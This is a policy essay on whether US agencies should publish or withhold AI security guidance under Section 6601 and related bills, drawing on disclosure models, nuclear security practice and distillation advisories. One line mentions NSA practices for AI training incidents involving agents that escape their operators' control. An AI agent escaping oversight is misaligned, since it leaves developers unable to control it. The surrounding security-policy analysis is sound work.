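This argument is also a reconstruction. Harris and Harris come close to it. They want better intelligence on Chinese AI to be a top priority and favour operations to disrupt rival projects. They think good intelligence could even let the United States choose not to build superintelligence if it seemed impossible to control. But they never say that published security advice would hinder intelligence gathering or disruption. They note that the government classifies its standards for preventing equipment from leaking signals. One motive may be to keep rivals from using the standards, but another may be that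 the standards could reveal what eavesdroppers can do.

Chinese developers can already read RAND's reports and NIST's catalogue of security controls, and they can consult their own intelligence services, which know a lot about how secrets are stolen. Better security at Chinese companies would also benefit Americans somewhat, because criminals could use a model stolen in China against targets anywhere. And as long as American companies have the best models, they have more to lose from theft than Chinese companies do.

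Supporters of restriction could argue that published guidance might protect Chinese models better than American ones, because China's government can order its companies to follow it, while American companies may ignore voluntary guidance. This is possible, but it matters only if Chinese companies don't already have equivalent advice. The US government also accepted this kind of drawback when it published the Advanced Encryption Standard for the whole world to use. The argument is somewhat persuasive for defensive techniques that only the NSA knows, but very weak for the ordinary measures that make up most guidance.

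### Half a warning can cause panic

In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI had undermined important encryption. Anthropic had privately shown a mathematical finding to several cryptographers but had not yet published it. An independent group of cryptographers then found no practical break of the standards in use. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) argues that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate" and that everyone should have waited for the disclosure.

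Her reasoning also applies to security guidance. A partial warning gives people reason to worry but no instructions, so a company might hurriedly replace the wrong system, or its customers might stop trusting a sound one. Knodel thinks that at such moments rumour and hype can threaten trust in secure communications more than the flaws do. She describes alarm, though, and doesn't estimate the harm it caused. VandeHei also reports that the government and the companies struggled to warn the public about AI's advances without causing panic.

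Knodel concedes that the cryptographers formed their group to provide calm advice, but announcing it led to more speculation because people took the coordination as evidence of a catastrophe. This counts against waiting. Once the public knows that experts are discussing something in private, silence may make the rumours worse, and an earlier full account might have ended them.

But nobody could responsibly have given a full account before the experts had checked the finding. A better lesson might be to announce nothing, not even the existence of a review, until the finding, the assessment and the advice can be published together. Keeping the secret gets harder as more people learn it. This lesson also supports only a short silence followed by full publication, so it gives little support to restricting guidance for years.

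## The case for publishing part and withholding part

Publishing is most useful for recommended measures, while the case for secrecy is strongest for intelligence sources, unrepaired weaknesses and the configuration of particular sites. Because one document can contain all of these, an agency can publish some passages and restrict or classify others. Both of the 2025 bills that called for AI security guidance from the NSA would have required the agency to do this.

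### Sorting a document passage by passage

Officials would split a document by asking, for each passage, how many defenders could act on it and how much it would help an attacker who didn't already know it. They would publish the passages that many defenders can use and withhold those that mainly help an attacker.

Most of the invented advice about two-person control of model weights is easy to divide this way. The agency would publish the rule, brief cleared staff about the bribes, and discuss each company's configuration only with that company. The warning that the rule often doesn't protect backups is harder to place because it would help both defenders and thieves. The agency could send it to the companies that store weights, give them time to fix their backups, and then publish it.

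American officials already split documents routinely. Executive Order 13526 requires them to mark which portions of a classified document are classified and at what level. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release any part of a requested record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for military and intelligence uses of AI, is public but provides for a classified annex, as did its 2024 predecessor, the *National Security Memorandum on AI*. In its encryption warning of December 2026, the NSA published its instructions but not all of its reasons.

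*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applies similar reasoning to private briefings for AI companies, and notes that some intelligence may be too sensitive to share even in those briefings.

### Two bills and a law

The House bill, H.R. 3919, is the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* of June 2025. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version, S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, that November. Neither bill became law on its own. Congress instead put a shorter provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), into the annual defence law enacted on 18 December 2025. The provision shares several phrases with the Senate bill, but it is unclear whether its drafters worked from that text.

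| | H.R. 3919 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified guidance | Required: "general guidelines and best practices" | Required: "detailed best practices, principles, and guidelines" | Allowed |
| Classified material | Allowed, for detailed methods and intelligence assessments | Allowed in an annex, and required for briefing service providers | Allowed |
| Final report to Congress | Within 270 days | Within 365 days | Not required |
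| Public version of that report | Required | Required | Not required |
| Consulting AI developers | Required | Required | Optional |

Both bills would have required the NSA to prepare a publicly available version of its final report and an unclassified version "suitable for dissemination to relevant individuals", including people in companies. The NSA could also have added a classified annex. The bills would therefore have allowed some unclassified material to be shared with relevant individuals without being made public.

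The two bills differed, however, on how much detail had to be unclassified. The House bill would have let the NSA put its detailed methods in the classified annex and required only general guidelines outside it. The Senate bill, which would probably have been more useful to engineers, required detailed, unclassified guidance on good practice, including ways to protect weights, vet staff and counter espionage.

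Neither bill guaranteed the public much. The requirement for a public version applied to the NSA's report to Congress about its guidance, not to the guidance itself. The NSA could have published a report with little detail and sent the detailed unclassified guidance only to chosen companies. But it would have had to publish something by a fixed date, and critics could have objected if the report lacked detail. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* quotes both senators on the danger of foreign theft and attack, but neither quotation explains why part of the result should be public.

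### What Section 6601 permits

Section 6601 requires the NSA's Director to identify weaknesses in advanced AI, the parts of the supply chain that would most help a hostile state, and strategies for defending them. The Director "shall publish" the resulting guidance to share it with government agencies, research entities and private companies, "as determined appropriate by the Director, at unclassified or classified levels".

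"Publish" here seems to include distribution to a limited audience, because the sentence covers classified guidance and nobody can make a classified document public without declassifying it. A reader could argue that "publish" usually means making something public, and that Congress would have written "issue" if it had meant less. Under the broader reading, the Director could put the whole guidance on the NSA's website, send an unclassified document to twelve companies, or show a Top Secret one to three. The Director could also split the guidance or give different companies different versions. The provision doesn't prevent a full public release or require even a public summary.

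This freedom lets the Director withhold the lists Congress asked for, of vulnerabilities and of the components most worth stealing, which a foreign intelligence service would want. It also lets the Director warn a supplier of an urgent threat without first preparing a public version.

The drawback is that the law protects none of the benefits of publication. Start-ups, chip designers and open-source maintainers get the guidance only if the Director thinks to share it with them. This omission matters more because guidance under Section 6601 is not binding, so it can only influence people who have read it. Lawfare points out that Section 1513 of the same law, by contrast, orders separate AI security standards that will become requirements in relevant defence contracts.

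### Whether the guidance exists

As of early December 2026, no public document appears to be labelled as the Section 6601 guidance. The NSA has released several documents on related subjects since the law passed. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* describes one from March 2026 that covers training data, models, hardware and outside services. The NSA document overlaps with what Congress asked for, but it deals with supply chain risk in general. The October practices for incidents in AI training mainly cover agents that escape their operators' control, not spies.

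In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of taking capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The weights never leave the developer's servers. According to the advisory, the companies sent millions of requests through cloud providers, shared subscriptions and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from.

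The advisory is probably neither the Section 6601 guidance nor part of it. Its executive summary presents it as an alert about these campaigns and doesn't mention the law. Section 6601 concerns theft by "nation-state adversaries", while the agencies blame companies acting "likely with Chinese government awareness". It is also unclear whether distillation counts as theft under Section 6601. Both bills defined technology theft to include the "exploitation of public interfaces", which would cover distillation, but Section 6601 adds no definition.

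A different line of policy explains the advisory better. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House publicly accused China of large-scale distillation in April 2026. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the administration planned to share information about such attempts with American AI companies. Two members of Congress evidently thought more guidance was still needed after the advisory. Their October bill, described in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

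The NSA may have delivered the Section 6601 guidance privately. NSPM-11 doesn't cite Section 6601, but it gave the agency and several departments 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships could include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and improving data centre security. On 8 December the NSA told Lotz that its collaboration with AI developers would let them build their technology "at full speed with confidence", but the quoted statement doesn't mention any guidance.

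Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA is still writing the guidance or has already given it to a few companies. Section 6601 allows either and sets no deadline. If Congress had enacted H.R. 3919 on the same day as Section 6601, the final report would have been due on 14 September 2026, and outsiders would now notice that it was missing.

### How nuclear regulators divide the text

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has for decades published part of its security requirements and withheld the rest. Its design basis threat describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. In 2007 the commission published a revised rule that described them in general terms as well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and able to attack through several entry points at once, possibly with an insider's help. They carry "suitable weapons", including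 automatic ones. The rule also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

The public rule describes the attack only in general terms. The NRC put details such as the number of attackers and the size of the bomb in separate documents, some classified and others protected as Safeguards Information, a legal category for sensitive but unclassified nuclear security material. Access to Safeguards Information requires a background check and a need to know. Plant operators get the numbers they need to plan their defences, and everybody else can still read the rule, comment on it and sue over it.

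The numbers are worth protecting because operators plan their defenses around them. If attackers knew what size of force a plant had prepared for, they could bring a larger one.

In 2005, Congress also required the NRC to stage a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years and to report the results to Congress in classified and unclassified forms. Citizens can therefore learn something about how plants perform against the threat, even though they cannot check its details.

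The nuclear system avoids the main weakness of split release because the NRC licenses every plant and so knows who has to act. It can give every operator the protected documents and inspect what the operator does with them. A vague public rule does little harm when nobody has to build a defence from it alone. In AI security, by contrast, an agency can find the frontier developers, but many of their suppliers would have only the public text.

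The public description of attackers is also more specific in AI security than in the nuclear industry, because RAND's security levels give the size and budget of each operation. Publishing these levels does less harm than publishing the nuclear numbers would, because they are rough classes and no developer has to treat them as the exact limit of its defences. An official estimate of what one company could withstand would be more like the nuclear details, and there would be a good case for keeping it secret.

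### Redaction in California and the EU

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, addresses a similar problem for AI companies, though here the company writes the document and decides what to remove. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights. Developers may redact what they must to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

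The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They also give the office a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries can leave out whatever would undermine the companies' safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

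Californians can expect a longer public document and a reason for each omission, but SB 53 doesn't routinely send the omitted passages to any official. The attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably demand them in an investigation. The EU code lets the regulator compare the summary with the full text from the start, but the public sees less and may not learn what is missing. It also puts several companies' security plans in one office, which gives spies another target.

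An agency could publish everything it safely can, give a reason for each omission, and send the full text to an independent reviewer. This would be easier in one respect for a body like the NSA, which has no trade secrets of its own to protect, although it may hold those of the companies it advises. Section 6601 does not require an agency to give reasons or to use an independent reviewer.

### A public measure can give away a secret weakness

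If the agency withholds the warning about backups but adds "including all backups" to its public rule on two-person control, a thief who reads the rule will guess that somebody found a problem with backups. Sorting by kind of content fails here because the same sentence recommends a measure and discloses a weakness.

Officials can reduce the problem by describing the result they want. "No single person should be able to obtain a complete copy of the weights from any system" covers backups without mentioning them. They could also list backups among a dozen other places to check. But neither method draws attention to backups, so a busy administrator may overlook them just as a thief would. If most companies do have this gap, it would probably be better to warn them privately and publish the explicit wording a few months later.

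The distillation advisory is a real example. It publicly recommends that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the stolen answers are worth less as training data. This tactic works best on a company that doesn't know about it. But the agencies also report that the Chinese companies already test answers for signs of defensive measures, so they may have learned little from the advice. Publication may even help developers if it makes distillers spend more time checking unaltered answers.

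### Vague public text may be useless

An agency that removes everything sensitive may be left with only vague advice, such as "apply appropriate controls". H.R. 3919 carried some risk of this because it called for only general guidelines outside the classified annex. Vague guidance could do harm if a supplier follows it and concludes that its systems can withstand an attack by a state.

A useful test is whether an engineer who has never seen the withheld part could carry out the measure and an auditor could check the work. The physical bandwidth limit in the draft SL5 standard passes it. Many measures against state attackers would probably pass too, since RAND's reports described them publicly without relying on classified annexes.

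Some measures can't be published in full. If the right setting for a monitoring system depends on a secret method of attack, the agency can say publicly only that monitoring is necessary. It should then state that fuller advice exists and explain how to request it, so that a supplier it overlooked can ask. Admitting that a restricted version exists reveals some information, but the NSA already does this when it lists the titles of restricted papers in its online library.

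### The agency judges its own withholding

Officials who split a document decide which passages stay secret, and outsiders cannot check whether the secrecy is necessary. Officials might withhold a passage because it would expose an informant, but also because it is embarrassing or would take too long to clear for release. Splitting can make unnecessary secrecy less noticeable than withholding the whole document would, because the published part gives an impression of openness.

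Outside review is one remedy. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised its design basis threat for nuclear plants. It found the process generally logical, but it also found that NRC staff had changed some recommendations after the nuclear industry objected to including certain weapons. The NRC attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. The GAO concluded that the process made them appear to be based on what the industry considered feasible to defend against. It published these findings without revealing how many attackers a plant must be able to defeat.

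Reviewers of this kind need clearances, time and a reason to look. The 2025 bills would have given the congressional intelligence committees a final report with a public version and possibly a classified annex, so that members could compare the two. Under Section 6601 the committees can still ask for the guidance, but nothing prompts them to. Even a diligent committee might not be able to say publicly what it thought the NSA should have released.

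Expiry dates need less effort from reviewers. An agency could attach a date or event to each withheld passage, such as a manufacturer shipping a repair, and then either publish the passage when that point arrives or record a new reason for withholding it. Executive Order 13526 already lets officials tie declassification to an event. Controlled unclassified information has no comparable default, so a warning about backups could stay restricted long after every company had fixed the problem. Expiry dates work well for weaknesses, which people eventually repair. Human sources may need protection for life, so outside review is a more useful safeguard for passages about them.

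## When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers: the formal accounts

Officials deciding which passages of a document to publish have to weigh how much each would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. Several scholars have modeled this comparison. None was writing about AI security guidance, and they used few numbers, but their models show which facts the decision depends on.

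### Why secrets wear out

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, noticed that experts in two fields gave opposite advice. Programmers said there was no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships". In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he tried to work out when each view is likely to be right.

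Swire asked how much a disclosure would help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed. He also asked how much it would help defenders by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them to the problem. Rating each answer low or high gives four cases. The table uses Swire's names for them, and the examples are invented.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
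|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: a reminder to use strong passwords | Open source: a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the names of the people who can approve a copy | Information sharing: a warning that most companies' backups escape the rule |

The table supports publishing the two-person rule and withholding the names, while publishing or withholding the password reminder makes almost no difference. The table doesn't settle whether to publish the warning about backups, because both answers are "high" and nothing shows which is higher. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), an otherwise admiring review, called the model "semi-mathematical" because it has rankings but no numbers.

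Swire thought secrecy suits the military because it knows who its own people are and can order them to improve a defence. Disclosure does more good when many outsiders use a system and nobody can contact only the friendly ones or make them act. AI security has features of both cases, since the US government can identify the frontier developers but not all of their suppliers, and its guidance is mostly voluntary.

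A hidden defence also loses its value faster when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire 2001), an early draft on the same subject, gives the example of a pit hidden under leaves. A trespasser may fall into it once, but those who survive will walk round it next time and tell their friends where it is.

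People who attack software can usually do all of this easily. Swire imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which trigger a trap that freezes the program for good. An attacker with one copy who picks at random has a 1 in 12 chance of getting in, but an attacker with twelve copies can try every way in and is sure to succeed.

AI developers face both attacks that can be repeated many times and attacks that can't. A thief abroad can probe a company's login pages thousands of times, but bribing a storage administrator is expensive, and a failed attempt may alert the company. On Swire's reasoning, secrecy should protect the company's precautions against bribery for longer than it protects the login system. The difference is smaller when the attacker is a state that can rehearse at home.

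Surveillance is an exception, because a trespasser who never sees the camera learns nothing about it. Defenders can also renew a secret by changing it, as they do with passwords. *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argues that the programmers' slogan is really Kerckhoffs's principle, which is about choosing secrets carefully rather than avoiding them. A good secret is easy to replace, and its owner can calculate how hard it would be to guess. A troopship's route is a poor secret by this standard, but the navy has no better option. An AI developer can change its alarm triggers every week but can't rebuild a weak data centre wall that often, so a developer that relies on hiding the wall is, like the navy, depending on a poor secret until it builds a better wall.

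Knowledge may also spread among attackers more slowly than the slogan suggests. The security experts Swire interviewed told him that many attackers followed a script and were stuck if one step failed. He thought this often left time to prepare a fix before announcing a flaw. In wartime, however, he thought it prudent to assume that a determined enemy state knows every flaw anyone has found.

### What the attacker already knows

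*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when a government should release information that could help terrorists. Its model has one government, which wants what is best for society, and one attacker, who chooses the target with the highest expected payoff.

In the simplest version, the government knows about a weakness in a single target. Releasing information makes the attacker more likely to find out about the target. It may also make an attack less likely to succeed, because the target's owner or outside experts can use the information to improve the defence. The government should release it if the improvement in defence outweighs the extra risk of discovery.

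Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker who knows about a weakness succeeds half the time unless someone repairs it. Nobody will repair it without publication, and publication has a 60% chance of leading to a complete repair. If the government publishes, the attacker is certain to know about the weakness, but it remains unrepaired only 40% of the time, so the chance of a successful attack is 40% × 50%, or 20%.

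If the government keeps quiet, the chance of a successful attack depends on how likely the attacker is to know about the weakness already. If that likelihood is 70%, the chance of a successful attack is 35%, and the government should publish. If it is 10%, the chance of a successful attack is 5%, and the government should keep the secret. The break-even point is 40%, which is the chance that the weakness survives publication. The government should publish if the attacker is more likely than that to know already.

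Deciding whether to disclose is harder when there are several targets, because an attacker who finds one well defended may move to another. Shapiro and Siegel point out that a government might keep quiet about one site to avoid driving attackers towards a site it values more. Driving thieves away from a leading AI developer would be an improvement if they turned to a company with a worse model, but not if they turned to a chip supplier that serves the whole industry.

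Shapiro and Siegel also modelled a race to find weaknesses that neither side knows about yet. The government first decides how much general information to release, such as data on how a system performs. More information speeds up both sides' searches. The attacker keeps looking for a better target until the likely benefit no longer justifies the effort of searching and the growing risk that the government has already fixed whatever turns up. Releasing information leaves attackers with little worth finding if defenders search much faster than they do, but any release does harm if attackers are much faster.

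Shapiro and Siegel expected defenders to be faster because a whole society's researchers can outthink a small terrorist group. That assumption is weaker for AI theft, where the attacker may be an intelligence service with thousands of analysts. Such a service can make better use of new information than a terrorist group can, which favours restriction, but it is also more likely to have the information already, which favours publication. The model therefore gives no general answer for hostile states, and somebody has to judge which effect is larger for each disclosure.

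Shapiro and Siegel think restricted release works best for a known weakness, because the government can contact the owner directly. It works less well when officials don't know what they are looking for. For example, two researchers used data from NIST's website to show that terrorists could evade a US border fingerprint system by degrading their prints. The system's managers had never considered this, so they had not thought to consult anyone with the right expertise. The researchers also found that scanning more fingers from people with poor prints would help even if terrorists knew exactly how the system worked.

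Telling the owner privately may not be enough either, since a company bears only part of the harm from an attack and so may not want to pay for a repair. American power companies kept few spares for their customised transformers, which take months to replace. They began to take stockpiling seriously only after many articles described the danger. An AI developer might likewise ignore a private warning about a risk that falls mostly on other people.

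The assumption of a well-meaning government is also doubtful. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 US homeland security officials from federal, state and local government and industry. Of these, 53% thought a political backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness and someone later attacked it, and 40% said they gave that possibility a lot of weight. An official who would take the blame for an attack after publication, but not for one after silence, has a reason to withhold too much.

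### When there is no easy patch

In February 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared misuse. Critics replied with arguments from software security, for instance that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed it to prepare. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments also apply to AI research.

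"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors that determine how much each side benefits from a publication. Attackers benefit less if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or heard of it from other attackers, if they can't understand it, or if they lack the money and skills to apply it. The same factors apply to defenders, whose benefit also depends on how many more people will start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

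The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For a detailed account of how to steal model weights, the zone probably excludes amateurs and the most capable states, but it might include a second-rank intelligence service or an unusually good criminal group. The zone also varies within a document, because attackers need skill to use a new idea but can run working code that they could never have written.

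Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing or that most of it is already in the literature. They want researchers to ask what policy they would like the whole field to follow. This is good advice when several agencies have found the same weakness and each could keep it quiet. It is less convincing for material already in print, because an agency that withholds its summary of RAND's reports can't remove the reports from the internet.

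They expect AI research to favour attackers more than software disclosure does, mainly because its misuse is harder to repair. A software patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. But many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already committed fraud by telephone using a synthetic version of a chief executive's voice. The fraud relied on people recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch.

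Automatic detection may not solve this. Researchers who built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, tested a system for detecting its articles. After they filtered out the articles the system caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the system could train on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defenders are often large technology companies, which learn less from publication because their own researchers might well have made the same discovery. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

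AI security guidance should do better than AI research on these criteria, because it is meant to help defenders and usually describes a remedy along with the problem. How quickly developers can apply the remedy varies, though. They can change who has access to a server the same day. Weaknesses in buildings are harder to fix. In 2003, Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and a lock, and said there was no simple and completely effective fix short of giving up master keys. Engineers also can't remove the human weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service exploits when it bribes an employee. Shevlane and Dafoe's worry is therefore much more relevant to weaknesses in buildings, chips and people than to ordinary software settings.

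### An illustration with ten developers

A small calculation with invented numbers combines these considerations. Ten AI developers each face a 20% chance of theft per year, and a protective measure cuts this to 10% for any developer that adopts it. Four developers adopt the measure if the agency sends its guidance only to chosen recipients, and seven adopt it if the agency publishes the guidance.

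Under restricted release, four developers each have a 10% annual risk of theft and six have a 20% risk, so the expected number of thefts is 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 per year. Under public release, seven have the 10% risk and three have the 20% risk, so the expected number is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Publication therefore leads to fewer expected thefts unless it also raises attackers' chance of success by more than about 23%, since 1.6 is about 23% more than 1.3.

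If there is an 80% chance that attackers already know everything in the guidance, publication can help them only in the remaining 20% of cases, so the break-even rise is five times as large, or about 115%. Restriction would then be the better choice only if the text more than doubled the success rate of attackers who did not already know its contents.

These results assume that every theft is equally harmful. Suppose instead that only theft of the leading developer's model matters, perhaps because the other nine models are no better than ones anybody can download. The leader is on the agency's list and adopts the measure either way. Its risk of theft is 10% under restricted release, and higher under publication if publication helps attackers at all. In that case restriction is better, because protecting the three extra adopters no longer matters.

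Supporters of publication could answer that the leader's security depends on companies not on the list. If publication persuaded a chip supplier to fix its products, and that cut the leader's risk from 10% to 9%, the break-even rise would go from zero back up to about 11%. Whether to publish may therefore depend on who supplies the leading developer as well as how far ahead it is.

### The questions that divide the two sides

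Each row of this table changes one assumption from the original case, in which the break-even rise is 23%, to show what people are really disagreeing about. Publication is better if the actual rise is smaller than the figure in the last column.

| Question | Changed assumption | Break-even rise in attackers' success |
|---|---|---|
| What do attackers already know? | There is a 50% chance that they know the content | 46% |
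| Who needs the advice? | A longer restricted list leads six developers to adopt the measure, not four | 8% |
| Do they act on it? | Publication leads five developers to adopt the measure, not seven | 7% |
| How fast can defenders repair weaknesses? | Publication helps attackers for only three months of the year | 92% during those months |
| How concentrated is the harm? | A theft from the leader, which adopts the measure either way, does ten times as much harm | 14% |

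Someone who agrees with Sella Nevo that the most capable states are years ahead of public knowledge will give a high estimate of how much attackers already know. But attackers as a group don't know everything. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software flaws made attacks spread faster.

It is easy to confuse who needs the advice with whether they will act on it. An agency can learn who needs it by finding out who supplies the frontier developers. Whether they act on it depends on money and persuasion, and restriction may make persuasion easier because officials can explain their reasons in a closed briefing. If a briefing convinced eight developers to adopt the measure, expected thefts would fall to 1.2, and restricted release would prevent more thefts than publication even if publication gave attackers no help.

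Repair time probably explains much of the disagreement between software engineers and people who protect buildings, who could accept the same model and still give opposite advice about the same document. An engineer who expects a patch next month sees publication as a brief risk followed by a lasting benefit. Someone responsible for a data centre that will stand unchanged for years sees a risk that lasts almost as long as the building.

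Disagreement about concentration is partly disagreement about how AI will develop. If one company is far ahead and its model could do exceptional damage in the wrong hands, the agency should care mainly about that company and can brief it in person. If a dozen companies have similar models, a thief will choose the least protected, so guidance that reaches eleven of them may achieve little. The calculation leaves out this last effect because it treats each developer's risk as independent of what the others do.

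A split release, in which the agency publishes the measure but withholds the weakness that prompted it, may work better than either full publication or restricted release. If the vaguer text led six developers instead of seven to adopt the measure and did not help attackers, expected thefts would be 1.4, fewer than under restricted release. Publishing everything would be better only if it raised attackers' success by less than about 8%.

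### What the models leave out

The calculation covers a single year and leaves out trust. Developers may ignore an agency's next warning if they learn that it knew about a weakness and said nothing, and they may stop reporting their own weaknesses if the agency has published them. Shapiro and Siegel include political backlash against officials and the public's right to know, but not how one decision affects the number of people who listen to the next. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave aside every benefit of openness other than security.

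The calculation also includes only one kind of attacker, as does Shapiro and Siegel's model. Suppose that half of each developer's risk comes from a state that already knows everything in the guidance, and half from criminals whose success rate would double if they read it. Attackers' success would then rise by 50% on average, well above the 23% break-even point, so on these numbers the agency should not publish. It would publish if it considered only the state, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers. A better model would also account for what each attacker would do with the stolen weights, since a state and a criminal gang might cause very different amounts of harm.

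AI is changing several of the numbers in these accounts at once. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. He found that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave some unchanged, with no single answer about which side it favours.

AI tools can help a less skilled attacker turn a general description in published guidance into a working attack. They can also help that attacker discover the weakness without any guidance, which reduces the harm that publication adds. As a result, Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone probably moves towards less skilled attackers, but it could become wider or narrower.

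Defenders can write patches and check their settings with the same AI tools that attackers use, so the dangerous period after a software flaw is disclosed may get shorter. Replacing a chip or a building still takes years, even if attackers can learn about its flaws quickly. AI could therefore make it safer to publish weaknesses in software but more dangerous to publish those in hardware.

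## What attackers gain from published security information

Attackers' gains from published security guidance are very hard to measure. A direct study would follow attackers before and after an agency published guidance to see whether those who read it succeeded more often, but attackers don't report what they read. An intelligence agency might overhear them discussing a guidance document, but disclosing this would reveal the interception. Even a full account of one theft could not show whether the thief would have failed without the document.

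The main studies of disclosure measure things that are easier to measure than what attackers gain from it. RAND judged how useful government maps would be to terrorists. Other studies counted attacks on software before and after a flaw in it was announced, or estimated how often two people independently find the same flaw. None of this research is about AI security guidance, and its relevance to the subject varies widely.

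### Maps and other government data

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies took some maps and site data off their websites. Two federal mapping agencies then asked RAND whether attackers could exploit what was still public. For its 2004 report, *Mapping the Risks*, RAND searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that published geospatial information, such as aerial photographs, nautical charts and descriptions of sites. It then selected 629 of their datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details about important places, and rated how useful each would be to someone planning an attack.

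Fewer than 6% of the datasets RAND examined, or at most 37, looked potentially useful to attackers. None was critical, which RAND defined as information an attack could not happen without. Fewer than 1%, or at most six, looked both useful and hard to find elsewhere, and agencies had already withdrawn those. RAND also sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government and often found the same information or better. For example, the location of one Californian oil platform was on a federal website, a company's nautical chart and a county map. RAND chose the datasets that looked most sensitive, so the useful share of all federal data was probably even lower.

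RAND's analysts worked through imagined attacks on various targets and decided what information each attack would need, rather than observing real attackers. They left out anything new that an attacker might learn by combining several sources, so the study can't settle the argument about the mosaic theory.

*America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a summary of the same study, explains why the shares were so low. The information attackers need to choose a target is plentiful, but the details they need to plan the attack, including a site's internal layout, weak points and current security practices, are scarce because owners don't normally publish them. Attackers are more likely to get these details by watching the site, reading textbooks and trade journals, or talking to people who know how such facilities work.

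This distinction is more useful for AI guidance than the percentages are. A map mostly helps attackers choose a target, and everyone already knows which companies have the best AI models. Guidance covers security practices, so some of it could be the scarce kind of information. The two-person rule adds little to what is in a textbook, but the warning about backups is the sort of detail that RAND's attackers would have struggled to find.

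Terrorists also have more options than most spies. A group that can't learn enough about one airport can attack another, or use a different weapon, so it rarely depends on any single fact. A foreign intelligence service that wants the best AI model has only a few companies to choose from, and it may be unable to do without a particular fact about one of them. RAND's finding that no dataset was critical may therefore understate how useful information is to somebody stealing a model.

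### Attacks after a software flaw becomes public

The data on software flaws is much better. A public catalogue gives each flaw a number and a publication date, and security software can recognise many of the attacks that use it.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) matched traffic recorded by 14 honeypots to 328 randomly chosen flaws, some still secret, some published without a patch and some patched. A honeypot is a computer with no legitimate users, set up to attract attacks, so its owner can assume that incoming traffic is hostile. The records covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

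One study compared changes in attacks on each flaw with changes in attacks on flaws that stayed secret. By this method, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Publishing a flaw and its patch together added 0.25, but the standard error was 0.20, so the true effect could easily have been zero.

A patch protects the computers it is installed on, but it can also help attackers target the rest by showing them what the software company changed. When a patch came out with the announcement of a flaw, the first attack came 16 days later on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch.

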